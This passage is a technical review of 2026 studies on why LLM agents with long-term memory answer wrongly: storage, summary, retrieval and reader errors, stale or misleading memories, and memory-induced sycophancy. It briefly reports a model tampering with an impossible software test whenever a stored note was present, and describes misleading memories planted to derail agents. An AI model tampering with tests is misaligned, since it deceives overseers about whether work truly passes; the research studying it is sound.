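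There are two reasons for caution about the ranking. Several people who wrote the benchmark also developed MemOS, which came first. Eight annotators checked 700 of the sessions and found 95.7% of the items correct, but they didn't check GPT-4o's grades.

### MemFail's four checks

HaluMem's scores cover a whole history, but they don't explain any particular wrong answer. Garg and colleagues start from a question and the memories needed to answer it. After the agent has answered, a judge model (gpt-5-mini) receives the question, the correct answer, everything in the store and everything the search returned. For each needed memory, it goes through four checks in order and stops at the first failure:

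1. If the store holds no trace of the memory, the judge records a storage error.
2. If the store holds a version that lacks a critical detail, it records a summary error.
3. If the stored version is sound but the search didn't return it, it records a retrieval error.
4. If the search returned it and the reader model still answered wrongly, it records a reasoning error.

The first check is deliberately lenient and counts a fact as stored even if it is attached to the wrong person. Most memory systems summarise and store in a single call, so the judge has only the final store from which to infer which operation lost information.

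In one of the tests, a short essay explains that a man named Thorne starts building miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system saved one entry about Thorne building automatons and another about a motivation chart with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes. Asked whether he would start a build with his motivation at 5, the reader model replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full new one but might tinker, when the correct answer is no. The memory passed the first check because it held traces of the rule, but it failed the second because it had lost the threshold. The reader model's cautious guess was sensible given those two entries.

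Garg and colleagues wrote five sets of tests, each meant to provoke a certain kind of failure:

| Test set | What the system has to remember | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional-Facts, easy (100 questions) | A rule about when someone does something, in one sentence of an essay | Summary |
| Conditional-Facts, hard (100) | The same kind of rule, spread over three separate sentences | Summary |
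| Persona-Retrieval (300) | Details from a longer essay about one person, with some questions about people the essay never mentions | Summary, but storage for Mem0 |
| Coexisting-Facts (100) | Two to five preferences, each from a different conversation, all needed for the answer | Retrieval |
| Long-Hop (92) | A chain of two to four linked facts, each from a different conversation | Retrieval |

The tests covered Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem, and no system did best throughout. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of linked items, did well on chains and conditions but badly on coexisting preferences, and Mem0 had the opposite pattern. Mem0's storage errors came from long essays, for which its writer model issued too few save commands to cover every detail. Stronger internal models rarely helped. Reasoning errors were close to zero on most tasks and didn't increase much when the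 search returned 20 entries rather than five. The exception was questions about people the essays never mentioned, where the reader model sometimes said it didn't remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits.

Human labels matched the judge's on 98.4% of 364 needed memories, and the six disagreements were all between neighbouring stages. Neither the people nor the judge found a reasoning error in that sample, which fits the claim that such errors are rare but leaves open how well the judge recognises one. The line between storage and summary errors is also less clear than the figure suggests. In one case that Garg and colleagues list as a storage failure, Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill, but the store says that Pixel watches birds on a windowsill and is often drawn to the one in the kitchen. By their own first check, the fact was stored and just the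 word "only" was missing.

To find out how much compression contributes to the errors, they added a baseline that saves every conversation word for word and searches the full texts. It can't make storage or summary errors, but its search can still miss facts it has stored. It did best on conditional facts, where the other systems tended to lose the condition. It did worst on chains and coexisting preferences, because nothing had linked the scattered facts or put them into a similar form for the search. It often beat at least one of the four systems but almost never all of them.

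### Storage and search varied separately

The verbatim baseline differs from the other systems in both what it stores and how easily a search can find it. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) varied the storage format and the search method independently. They stored the LoCoMo conversations as raw chunks of three turns, as extracted facts in the style of Mem0, or as one summary per session. They searched each store by similarity of meaning (cosine), by shared keywords (BM25), or by both. When they used both, GPT-5.2 chose the best five entries from the combined results. GPT-5-mini answered the same 1,540 questions with each of the nine combinations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

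| Stored as | Similarity | Keywords | Both, re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

The best search method is 20 points more accurate than the worst, averaged across storage methods. Yuan and colleagues found that the storage method changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, and they conclude that developers would gain more from better retrieval than from more sophisticated ways of writing to memory. Raw chunks, which require no model calls to produce, scored best in two of the three columns of the results table.

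The table supports a weaker conclusion. In the keyword column, accuracy varies by 13.3 points between storage methods, more than the stated 3 to 8. Keyword search also accounts for most of the 20-point range. Without it, switching search methods changes accuracy by 3 to 5 points in each row, while switching storage methods changes it by almost 8 in each column. A developer who already uses similarity search, as most do, might therefore gain more by storing raw text than by adding a re-ranker. These results are for one reader model, one benchmark and a limit of five entries.

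Yuan and colleagues also had a model assign a cause to every wrong answer. Retrieval failures affected 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the combination. Utilisation failures, in which the reader model received at least one relevant entry but still answered wrongly, stayed between 4% and 8%. Answers that contradicted the retrieved entries, the only ones they call hallucinations, made up 0.4% to 1.4%.

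The retrieval category is wide enough to include cases where the store never held enough detail to answer the question, so it would cover Thorne's lost threshold, even though the writer model caused that error. The judge also tended to overuse this category. Human annotators labelled 39 of 200 wrong answers as utilisation failures, and the judge labelled 16 of those as retrieval failures. It labelled only seven retrieval failures as utilisation failures.

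A record can also be missing because the system deleted it to save space. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, tested memories of limited size that had to discard some entries before any question arrived. When the memory kept only the most recent entries, all 319 apparent retrieval failures were deletions, which a better search could not have recovered. Huang also found that choosing entries in light of the question raised recall by 15.5 percentage points when access to the stored entries was held fixed. An earlier comparison had overstated this gain, at 68.7 points, because it changed storage and search together.

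### Memories that arrive and mislead

All of these tests assume that a memory which reaches the reader model ought to help. *MemSyco-Bench* is about cases where it should carry little or no weight. In its creators' term, an agent shows memory-induced sycophancy when it follows a user's past belief or preference although the evidence or the task calls for something else. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, wrote five kinds of task:

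- The memory has no bearing on a factual question. The user associates Australia with Sydney, and the question asks for the capital.
- The memory applies to a different situation. The user likes the cheapest transport when travelling alone, but this trip includes tired parents, one with knee pain.
- The memory conflicts with evidence. The user prefers a familiar AI model for summarising finance reports, while the evidence favours another.
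- A newer memory has replaced it. The user once disliked music theory and now wants to study chord progressions.
- The memory is valid and should shape the answer, as when someone who likes slow dramas asks for a film.

They then checked whether the search had returned the memory or evidence needed to answer each question. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, 61% to 62% of all errors by Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem occurred even though it had. The proportion varied widely by task and system. On conflicts with evidence, A-Mem retrieved the necessary material but still failed in 74% of cases, while LightMem failed to retrieve it in 96% of cases.

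The tasks with replaced memories are closest to the case of the stale Lisbon budget. When Mem0's search returned only the newer memory, the agent answered correctly 53% of the time. When it returned both the old and the new, accuracy fell to 26%. A-Mem returned both in almost every case and scored 24%. The model often received the correct record but followed the stale one. Whether to blame the reader model is partly a matter of choice, since the memory system had kept the outdated entry without marking it as outdated.

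A model's answer also isn't reliable evidence that it used a memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between keeping a record, retrieving it, using it and improving as a result, and notes that the right way to use a record may be to reject it. By that standard, an agent that reads a record naming Sydney as Australia's capital and answers Canberra has used its memory correctly.

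Changing only the reader's instructions can reduce some of these errors, which suggests that the reader is at least partly responsible. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate. With the full conversation in its prompt, the model performed 31.6% better on conflicts with evidence. But the same instruction made it perform 13% to 21% worse on the tasks where it should have used the memory, and the average effect over all tasks was slightly negative for Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem.

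### Why the studies blame different stages

The studies seem to contradict each other about how often the reader model is at fault. *EvalMem* adds a fourth count, from seven memory systems that ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini.

| Study | What the questions require | When the study blames the reader model | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Recalling rules, preferences and chains of facts | Every needed memory arrived intact and the answer was wrong | Close to never on most tasks |
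| *EvalMem* | Recalling facts from LoCoMo conversations, or declining to answer | The model fails even when given clean, complete evidence | 6.5% of all questions |
| Yuan and colleagues | Recalling facts from LoCoMo conversations | At least one relevant entry arrived and the answer was wrong | 4% to 8% of all questions |
| Xiang and colleagues | Judging whether and how a memory applies | The needed memory arrived and the answer was wrong | 61% to 62% of errors in three systems |

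Part of the gap arises because two of the studies report a share of all questions and one reports a share of the errors. The difference in tasks explains much more. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the answer usually follows once the needed entry is retrieved, and none of the five test sets includes a fact that changes. Xiang and colleagues chose questions where the entry can tempt the agent into a wrong answer. They also applied their check to four older benchmarks, including LoCoMo and LongMemEval, where the agent retrieved the evidence but still answered wrongly on only 5.8% to 13.7% of all questions. It failed to retrieve the evidence and answered wrongly on 47.4% to 66.1%. Errors after successful retrieval therefore made up at most 22% of the two kinds combined, about a third of the share the same team found on its own tasks.

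The diagnosis also depends on how each method defines its errors. If the agent receives both the March and April entries for Lisbon and answers $1,200, Garg and colleagues' judge would find the April entry stored, intact and retrieved, and would record a reasoning error. Yuan and colleagues would call it a utilisation failure. EvalMem would test the reader model again with clean evidence. If that evidence contained only the April message, the model would presumably answer $1,500 and pass, so EvalMem would record no fault in the reader, though it might record that irrelevant text had diluted the search results.

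Classifications also differ when a search returns only part of the evidence. In one of the Long-Hop chains, Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The search returned only the first of these facts, and the agent guessed that Carlos ends up backing up files. Garg and colleagues class this as a retrieval failure because two of the needed facts were missing. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, it is a utilisation failure because the search returned at least one relevant entry.

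Sometimes the reference answer is doubtful. One of the few reasoning errors that Garg and colleagues describe concerns Marek, who gives his carved wooden coin only to people he has known for at least seven years. A friend of eight years asks whether he will get it. The agent answered "Probably — but not guaranteed", and the judge marked this wrong because the reference answer is yes. But under Marek's rule, seven years makes a friend eligible for the coin without guaranteeing it. The stored entry was even vaguer, with Marek "usually" ready to offer the coin after seven years. The agent's answer is arguably better than the reference answer, so the error may be in the benchmark. *MemTrace* has a separate label for this possibility.

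The share of errors attributed to the model depends on the rest of the system, even when the reader model, questions and definitions stay the same. In Yuan and colleagues' results, utilisation failures made up 8% of wrong answers when keyword search ran over extracted facts, and 33% when re-ranked search ran over raw chunks. The reader model, GPT-5-mini, misused its evidence on 3.9% of all questions in the first case and 6.2% in the second. The share rose mostly because the better search had removed many other errors.

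### Invented histories and single labels

A known correct record is possible only because language models wrote most of these histories, and the models may have made them tidier than real ones. Garg and colleagues say that their conversations may cover a narrower range than those in a deployed system, and that their scores are a guide to kinds of failure rather than a forecast of performance. Huang found that searching by meaning gave exactly the same recall as searching by keywords on synthetic data. Searching by meaning did better on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, so the tie came from the way the synthetic data was generated.

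Most of the histories are also fixed transcripts, so the tested assistant's replies can't change what the user says next. EvalMem includes a set of 962 questions where a simulated user replies to each memory system's own assistant, with safeguards to ensure every system receives the same facts. Retrieval faults were again the most common in this set, at 25.9% of all questions, compared with 9.7% for writing faults and 5.0% for faults in the reader model.

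Checking whether a memory was saved requires searching the store, and if the search misses an entry, the judge will wrongly count it as a failure by the writer model. EvalMem measured this problem on LoCoMo. An ordinary search found 70.2% of the evidence in the store, so nearly three in ten sound memories would have looked like writing failures. A more thorough search, which also used the source passage as a query, found 95.6%.

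Assigning each error to the first failed check hides any later failures. If the Lisbon entry has lost the words about flights and the search would have missed it anyway, Garg and colleagues' method records only the summary error. A developer will discover the retrieval error only after fixing the summary. *LongMemEval-V2* also allows only one error type per wrong answer. EvalMem runs its three tests in parallel and can give one answer several labels. This is better for planning repairs, but the percentages can no longer be added up to a total.

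Giving an answer several labels still doesn't show what would fix it. EvalMem found retrieval faults on 22.1% of LoCoMo questions, writing faults on 7.7% and reader-model faults on 6.5%. It then tested an extra index, built from each system's own stored entries to make them easier to find. Average accuracy rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The gain may have been small because the index wasn't very good, or also because many of the labelled answers had a second fault that would have kept them wrong.

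## Changing the memory while the model stays the same

To find out whether a different memory would have corrected an answer, an investigator can change the memory and ask the same model the same question again. In y = A(R, q), where A is the reader model, R the retrieved text and q the question, only R changes, so any change in the answer y beyond random variation comes from R.

For the stale Lisbon budget, the investigator would replace the $1,200 entry with the April figure of $1,500 and ask again. If the agent now answers $1,500, the stale entry caused the error. If it still answers $1,200, it is getting the figure from somewhere else, perhaps an earlier message left in the prompt. If it answers $1,800, the reader model has a problem that correcting the record won't fix.

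### What to put in the memory's place

The choice of replacement determines what the comparison can reveal:

| What the model receives instead | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| No memory | Whether the memory helped or harmed |
| A reference memory (correct and current) | Whether a good record would have fixed the answer |
| The same memory with one value deliberately changed | Whether the model takes that value from its memory |
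| An unrelated memory of similar length | Whether any extra text would have had the same effect |

Unrelated memories are a useful control because removing a memory also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the answer. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, wrote helpful and misleading memories of equal length and structure for agents that carry out tasks on websites. They also tried memories from unrelated tasks on the same site, which changed success rates by no more than 3 percentage points. A misleading memory, shown at every step, lowered the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B by 20.8 points. The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because they picked 77 tasks whose outcomes were already known to change with the memory.

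Random variation is a bigger problem. Most assistants choose each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Chen, Bai and Yuille avoided this by having the models always choose the most likely next token. In *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 30 LongMemEval questions twice on commercial models with nothing changed, and nine answers switched between right and wrong. An investigator who asks a question only once with each memory could easily mistake such a switch for an effect of the memory.

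Repeated runs help distinguish the memory's effect from chance. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tampered with an impossible software test in all six runs with a stored note and in none of the six runs without memory, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

### Planting a value that nobody would guess

Suppose the investigator changes the stored Lisbon budget to $1,000 and the agent answers $1,000. The agent may have read the figure in its memory, but a model with no memory might also have guessed a round number. If the investigator instead stores $1,137 and the agent repeats it, the agent almost certainly didn't guess.

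*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same principle to detect what a model has memorised in training. The researchers hide four-digit codes in the training examples, then compare the probability the model assigns to the right code with the probabilities it assigns to all the others. There are 10,000 possible codes, so a model that had never seen the right one would rank it first about once in 10,000 tries. Some tests also put a different value in the prompt, to separate what the model learned in training from what it picked up from the prompt.

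When an agent repeats a planted claim, the model may have learned that claim in training instead of getting it from the memory. For example, many people mistakenly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model could have learned the error from them. *SynthWorlds* (2025) avoids this problem with two matched sets of documents. One describes real people and places, and the other gives the same facts under invented names, so facts the model learned in training don't help. If the agent repeats a planted claim about an invented city, the claim can only have come from the memory.

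A memory can also affect an answer without containing it. In one case in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent had learned from its memory to double the total in a certain kind of arithmetic problem. A new problem used the same wording but asked only for the total, which was 61. The agent answered 122, even though it also worked out the correct answer. This suggests that the error came from the memory, because an arithmetic slip could have produced many wrong numbers other than exactly twice the total.

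Multiple-choice tests make this harder. With three options, a model that chooses at random will pick the planted answer about a third of the time, so a result only slightly above a third is weak evidence.

### One meeting room and four memories

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, used three-option questions of this kind to measure how often models follow outdated memories. They tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, the model has to book the room for a meeting, and the correct choice is Room B. Only the stored memory changes:

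| Condition | Stored memory |
|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing |
| Clean | The meeting is in Room B |
| Stale | The meeting is in Room A |
| Explicit conflict | Both Room A and Room B |

They rotated the three options through every position and averaged the results, so a habit of choosing the first option couldn't affect the score. They then calculated two quantities:

```
stale-value reliance = answers that give the outdated value / all answers
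accuracy change      = accuracy with the memory − accuracy with no memory
```

The test has two suites of 150 scenarios each. In the "Benefit" suite, the memory is the only source for the answer. In the "Safety" suite, the prompt also contains a current calendar entry that gives Room B. Hu and Ramachandran made the stale note in the Safety suite more convincing in steps, for instance by giving it a later date. These are the rates of stale-value reliance:

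| Model | Benefit: stale note only | Benefit: both values in memory | Safety: plain stale note | Safety: most convincing stale note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 1.7B | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Hu and Ramachandran describe the first column as over-trust, which seems harsh when the models had nothing else to go on. With a clean note, the same four models chose the right room at rates of 0.94 to 1.00, almost exactly the rates at which they followed the stale one. They used whatever note they were given, so these errors are purely memory-borne. The larger models made slightly more of them because they followed the notes more consistently.

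The accuracy change for these errors was only −0.33 to −0.37. Without memory, the models were right about a third of the time by chance, so their accuracy could fall by only about that much. In the Safety suite, where accuracy without memory was at least 0.98, the 8B model followed the stale note every time, which reduced its accuracy to zero. An evaluation should report both quantities because the accuracy change depends heavily on the model's accuracy without memory.

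Chen, Bai and Yuille found the same pattern on websites. The five models they tested began to follow the misleading memory on 63% to 72% of the tasks. On those tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 49.0% to 23.5%, but the weaker Gemma-4-E4B's fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%.

### When the stale note looks newer

In the last two columns of the table, larger models ignored a plain stale note when they also had the calendar, but they were the most easily misled once the note looked current. The 8B model went from never following the note to following it every time.

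To find out which features mattered, Hu and Ramachandran tested all 16 combinations of making or not making four changes. These were removing the label that identified the text as notes, giving the note a later date than the calendar entry, attributing it to an official source, and placing it first in the prompt. The later date raised reliance by 0.52 in the 4B model and 0.56 in the 8B model, compared with 0.26 and 0.15 in the two smaller ones. Removing the label raised it by 0.23 to 0.39, with no clear trend by size, and an official source raised it by only 0.11 to 0.14. Placing the note first made the 0.6B model follow it more often and the 4B and 8B models less often, but the increase didn't recur in a Llama model comparable to the 0.6B one.

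Reliance on the note jumped when it was dated one day later than the calendar entry, and a larger gap made little further difference. A separate test showed that the larger models read the dates correctly. Their reliance on the note is therefore fairly sensible, because the later of two conflicting records is usually right. The false date is an error in the record, and a model that pays closer attention to dates will be misled by it more often. Restoring the label removed the jump, so the models could disregard the note when they had another reason to doubt it.

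Removing the stale item was the most reliable remedy. With both items unmarked in the prompt, the four models were right 37% to 49% of the time. Adding a source and date to each item raised accuracy to 90% for the 4B model and 95% for the 8B model, but only to 79% for the 0.6B model and 72% for the 1.7B model. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the stale item, all four models scored between 95% and 100%, which confirms that it had caused most of the errors.

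The largest model in the main comparison has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial assistants. The four models also differ in their training, so size may not explain their different results. When a stale note was their only source, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters followed it at similar rates, 0.96 and 1.00, while the 1-billion version followed it at a rate of 0.46. Everything the models read, including the calendar entry, was fixed text in a prompt, so the study doesn't show what an agent would do if it could check the calendar again.

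The problem also occurs with documents. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item as a document instead of a memory, the 0.6B model followed it twice as often (0.62 against 0.31). For the 8B model, the difference was too small to matter.

### When intact records don't reach the model

A memory store usually contains both the text of its records and marks showing which records are current, replaced or deleted. Software uses these marks to decide what the model receives. Liu and colleagues damaged only the marks, leaving the text unchanged.

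In one case, a user asks for this week's to-do list, which has two items. Both are in the memory store, and the software normally passes both to the model. Liu and colleagues removed the status information from one item, and the software then passed on only the other. They ran the case with six models: Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All six answered correctly with both items, wrongly with only one, and correctly again after the status information was restored.

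The study used four kinds of damage:

- Missing: the information that shows whether a record is valid disappears.
- Stale: a record that a newer one had replaced counts as current again.
- Flipped: a status changes to its opposite.
- Conflicting: incompatible records count as current at the same time.

Liu and colleagues applied these faults to 731 questions from three benchmarks. Three of the four faults made sense for 618 questions, and two made sense for the other 113, which gives 618 × 3 + 113 × 2 = 2,080 matched pairs of an intact and a damaged memory. For each pair, they also tested a repaired version with the original marks restored.

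The damage changed the text the model received in 2,002 of the pairs, and scores in those pairs fell by an average of 26.0 points. In the remaining 78, the model received the same text as before, so its score should have stayed about the same; the average drop was 1.3 points. The automatic scorer used for these averages was crude and agreed with a more careful assessment on only 60 of 96 LongMemEval answers.

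Liu and colleagues therefore graded a smaller set of answers more carefully, including answers to 148 LongMemEval cases, each with an intact, a damaged and a repaired memory. The models answered 70.9% correctly with the intact memory and 30.4% with the damaged one, a loss of 40.54 points. Repairing the marks brought accuracy back to 69.6%. Since the 148 cases were not a random sample, the loss across all the LongMemEval pairs could be larger or smaller. They also created the faults themselves, so the result doesn't show how often such faults occur in real products.

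Comparing each record with its source would reveal no errors in any of these cases, because the text was intact. A better reader model would often not have helped either. If one of two to-do items never reaches the model, the model can't recover it by reasoning. The investigator has to check which records reached the model and why the others did not.

On the 351 questions where Liu and colleagues could test both stale records and missing information, stale records lowered each model's score by 12 to 14 points more. This comparison relies on the crude scorer, but the difference appeared in all six models.

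### An update that nobody announces

In those experiments, the store already marked which records were current. Real users often don't say when a change in their circumstances makes an earlier statement out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day, then months later mentions a broken leg and asks how to recover. Nothing in the second message contradicts the first, but an assistant planning the week's commute should no longer suggest cycling.

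STALE has 400 such scenarios, buried in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In half the results, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the rest, a change in one fact affects another, as with the leg and the bike. Chao and colleagues ask three questions about each scenario. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine language models they tested, responded correctly:

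| Probe | Example | Same fact changed | Another fact affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly whether the old fact still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Take the old fact for granted | The user cycles every day, so plan their bike maintenance | 30% | 14% |
| Mention neither the old fact nor the new one | Suggest a commute plan for this week | 71% | 55% |

Its average over the six figures was 55.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% and GPT-4o-mini 8.7%.

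These models received the conversation itself, including both relevant messages, so no writer model or search could have lost the update. The reader therefore made the errors, except where the expected answer is debatable, as some are even though experts reviewed all 400 scenarios. In one scenario, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by the dry heat, in a boot. The model is supposed to infer that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

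Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, all with GPT-4o-mini. In the best of them, LightMem, the search returned the new message 77.5% of the time on the first two probes. LightMem still gave the wrong answer in 56% of those cases when asked directly and in 99% when the question assumed the old fact was true. The old message usually ranked above the new one, because a question about cycling is more similar to a message about cycling than to one about a broken leg.

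Ranking can't explain all the errors. When the question mentioned neither fact, the old message came first only about a quarter of the time, yet LightMem failed in 79% of the cases where it had found the new one. To act on the update, the reader has to infer that a broken leg rules out cycling, which neither the question nor the store states. LightMem could have made that connection earlier, when the new message arrived. The old message was then among the three most closely related entries in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

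Making the connection when the memory is written can help a lot. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that checks which older beliefs each new message affects and retires the ones that no longer hold. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The five existing systems scored between 5.1% and 17.8% with the same model. The comparison favours CUPMEM somewhat, since its developers also wrote the benchmark. CUPMEM also blocks false assumptions in a question before the model answers, so the gain can't come from cleaner records alone. On the commute-plan type of question, it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

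The STALE score alone doesn't show how much of the error comes from the old message. An investigator could delete the message about cycling and ask for a commute plan again. If the model still recommends the bike, it has failed to take the injury into account, and the old message didn't cause the error.

### An outdated map can be worse than no map

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, compared an outdated memory with none at all. Their agents crossed a frozen lake on a grid of 64 squares, where stepping into a hole is fatal. The memory was a map with one entry for each square, such as a note that the square is safe to walk on. Before the agent set off, some safe squares became holes and some holes froze over. The prompt always included the complete current grid, so the agent could have ignored the map.

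When the changes occurred in clusters, about 14% of the entries were out of date. The table shows how often the agents died in 250 attempts per condition. For the last column, the model first checked the map against the current grid and removed the entries it judged outdated.

| Model | No map | Outdated map | Map after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
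| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, died more than twice as often with the map as without it. The map mostly did less harm to the newer models. In another version of the test, where squares changed during the journey, GLM-5.1 died slightly less often with the outdated map.

The length of the map can't explain GPT-4o's deaths, because most of the entries remained after the check and the death rate still fell almost to the level without a map. The 28.0% death rate without a map reflects the model's own failures, since GPT-4o walked into holes that it could see. The outdated map accounts for the other 46 percentage points.

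The fatal attempts also differed in length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 died after an average of 7.8 steps with the outdated map, as though it were walking straight along a route the map showed as safe, and after 16.1 steps without a map. An evaluation that recorded only the deaths would have treated both as the same kind of error.

### Accurate memories can also do harm

Because the map was out of date, it would be easy to conclude that a memory must be false or stale whenever the agent does better without it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, show that this is wrong. (Chen, Bai and Yuille use the same name for a different set of tests.)

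In one task, a model has to make 24 from the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1. Without memory, Gemini 3 Flash Preview finds the solution 4! × 1 × 1 × 1, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. With a memory of similar puzzles it had solved with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, it keeps trying those four operations and misses the factorial. Every solution in the memory is correct and relevant. In another task, a user who previously asked for production data in a strict XML template now wants a battery voltage as a plain number, but the model returns the full template.

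Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored an average of 85.2% without memory and 71.2% with the best of the five memory methods. The score reflects format, relevance and efficiency as well as correctness. One of the four task groups is designed to plant false beliefs about safety, so it isn't evidence about accurate memories. Without that group, the average still falls from 81.6% to 71.7%.

A further comparison shows that the extra text alone didn't cause the harm. In one history, a user explains that epinephrine, the standard emergency treatment for a severe allergic reaction, is unsafe for a particular child with a rare condition. When then asked about a different, healthy child who is in shock after a bee sting, the model correctly recommends epinephrine. In the other history, the user states the same fact about the first child but also abuses the assistant for having suggested the drug. This time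 the model doesn't recommend it for the healthy child. Across all tasks of this kind, correctness was 92.3% without memory, 91.1% with the calm history and 66.4% with the abusive one.

The information about the first child was true in both histories. If an investigator removed the memory and the answer improved, they could correctly conclude that the memory had caused the error, but not that the memory was false. Only a comparison with the source record can show whether the memory was true.

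The remedy may instead be to change how the model uses its memories. Wang and colleagues added an instruction that warns the model when past experience might not apply. With the same LightMem memory system, the warning raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score by 14.9 points on a sample of 200 tasks, but Qwen3-30B's by only 2.5.

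## Changing the model that reads the memory

When an agent gives wrong answers, developers often switch to a stronger model. They can test whether the original model was at fault by changing only the model that reads the memory and keeping the question and retrieved text the same. If a stronger model answers correctly from the same text, the original model misused good evidence. If every model gives the same wrong answer, the text is more likely to be the cause, although several models can share a weakness.

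### Why a better reader can't restore a lost fact

In the Lisbon example, the writer model left out that the $1,200 budget excludes flights. Suppose half of all users exclude flights from such a budget and half include them, and the writer always omits this detail. The reader model then receives the same sentence for both groups, so whatever it assumes about flights will be wrong for half the users, however capable it is.

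Information theory states this as a general limit. Let F be a private fact, m the memory text the reader receives and y its answer. The mutual information I(F; m) measures, in bits, how much m reduces our uncertainty about F. It is one bit if m settles a question with two equally likely answers, and zero if m leaves us no wiser. If the fact can reach the reader only through m, then

```
I(F; y) ≤ I(F; m)
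```

This is the data-processing inequality. A reader can rearrange or lose information in m, but can't add to it. In the flights example, I(F; m) is zero, so I(F; y) is zero too.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves the corresponding result for any language model: its output can't carry more information about the right answer than its input does. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, apply the inequality to the writing step. (They sell a memory product, but the inequality doesn't depend on it.) A compressed record can't tell a reader more about a future answer than the original conversation D could. Together, the two results give

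```
I(F; y) ≤ I(F; m) ≤ I(F; D)
```

A better reader model can narrow the gap between y and m, but not the gap between m and D, which arose when the writer model saved the record.

### When the limit doesn't apply

The argument assumes that the reader model can get the fact only from the memory. Public facts are often in the model's training data too, though a private budget is not. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested two reader models on facts that change over time, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. Without any memory store, one scored 8.8% and the other 24.4%.

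The prompt may also contain evidence against the bad record, like the calendar entry in Hu and Ramachandran's tests or the message about the broken leg in STALE. The choice of reader can then matter a lot. Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same statement first for all 468 test questions. In one of them, outdated versions of the fact tended to fill the rest of the results, with no dates shown. That system was less accurate than the other by 29.5 percentage points with one reader and 65.6 with another.

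The model can also look up the source. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive of four records, each containing a yes or a no with equal probability. The question is about one of them, and the memory holds only that record's address. The address carries no information about the answer, so I(F; m) is zero. But a reader that may open one record is always right if it has the address. Without the address, it opens the wrong record three times out of four and has to guess, so it is wrong 3/8 of the time. The inequality still holds, because the answer now comes from the archive, not the memory.

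In tests on LongMemEval-S, a writer model compressed each history into at most 4,096 bytes without seeing the question. From this summary alone, DeepSeek Flash scored 38.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 45.0%, so changing the reader made a difference of about 6 points. Adding passages from the original conversation raised the scores to 59.8% and 64.2%, gains of 21 and 19 points. The two models are fairly close in ability, so a bigger upgrade might have gained more. The original passages helped much less on PersonaMem, a benchmark about users' changing preferences, where they added only 1.5 and 3.9 points.

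The prompt can also distort a comparison of readers. On LoCoMo, Lin and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and rewrote the instructions. DeepSeek Flash scored 9.0 points lower with the whole history than with search results under one set of instructions, but 1.1 points higher under the other. GPT-4.1-mini's results changed much less. An investigator who tries two readers with a single prompt may be measuring which model the prompt suits.

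Finally, a reader can decline to answer. This recovers nothing, but it spares the user a false statement.

### Correcting a mistake from a note

Reclaim evaluation, which a single researcher introduced in a June 2026 preprint, tests the argument directly. It measures whether a model can correct an old mistake in a new session when all it has from the old session is a short note.

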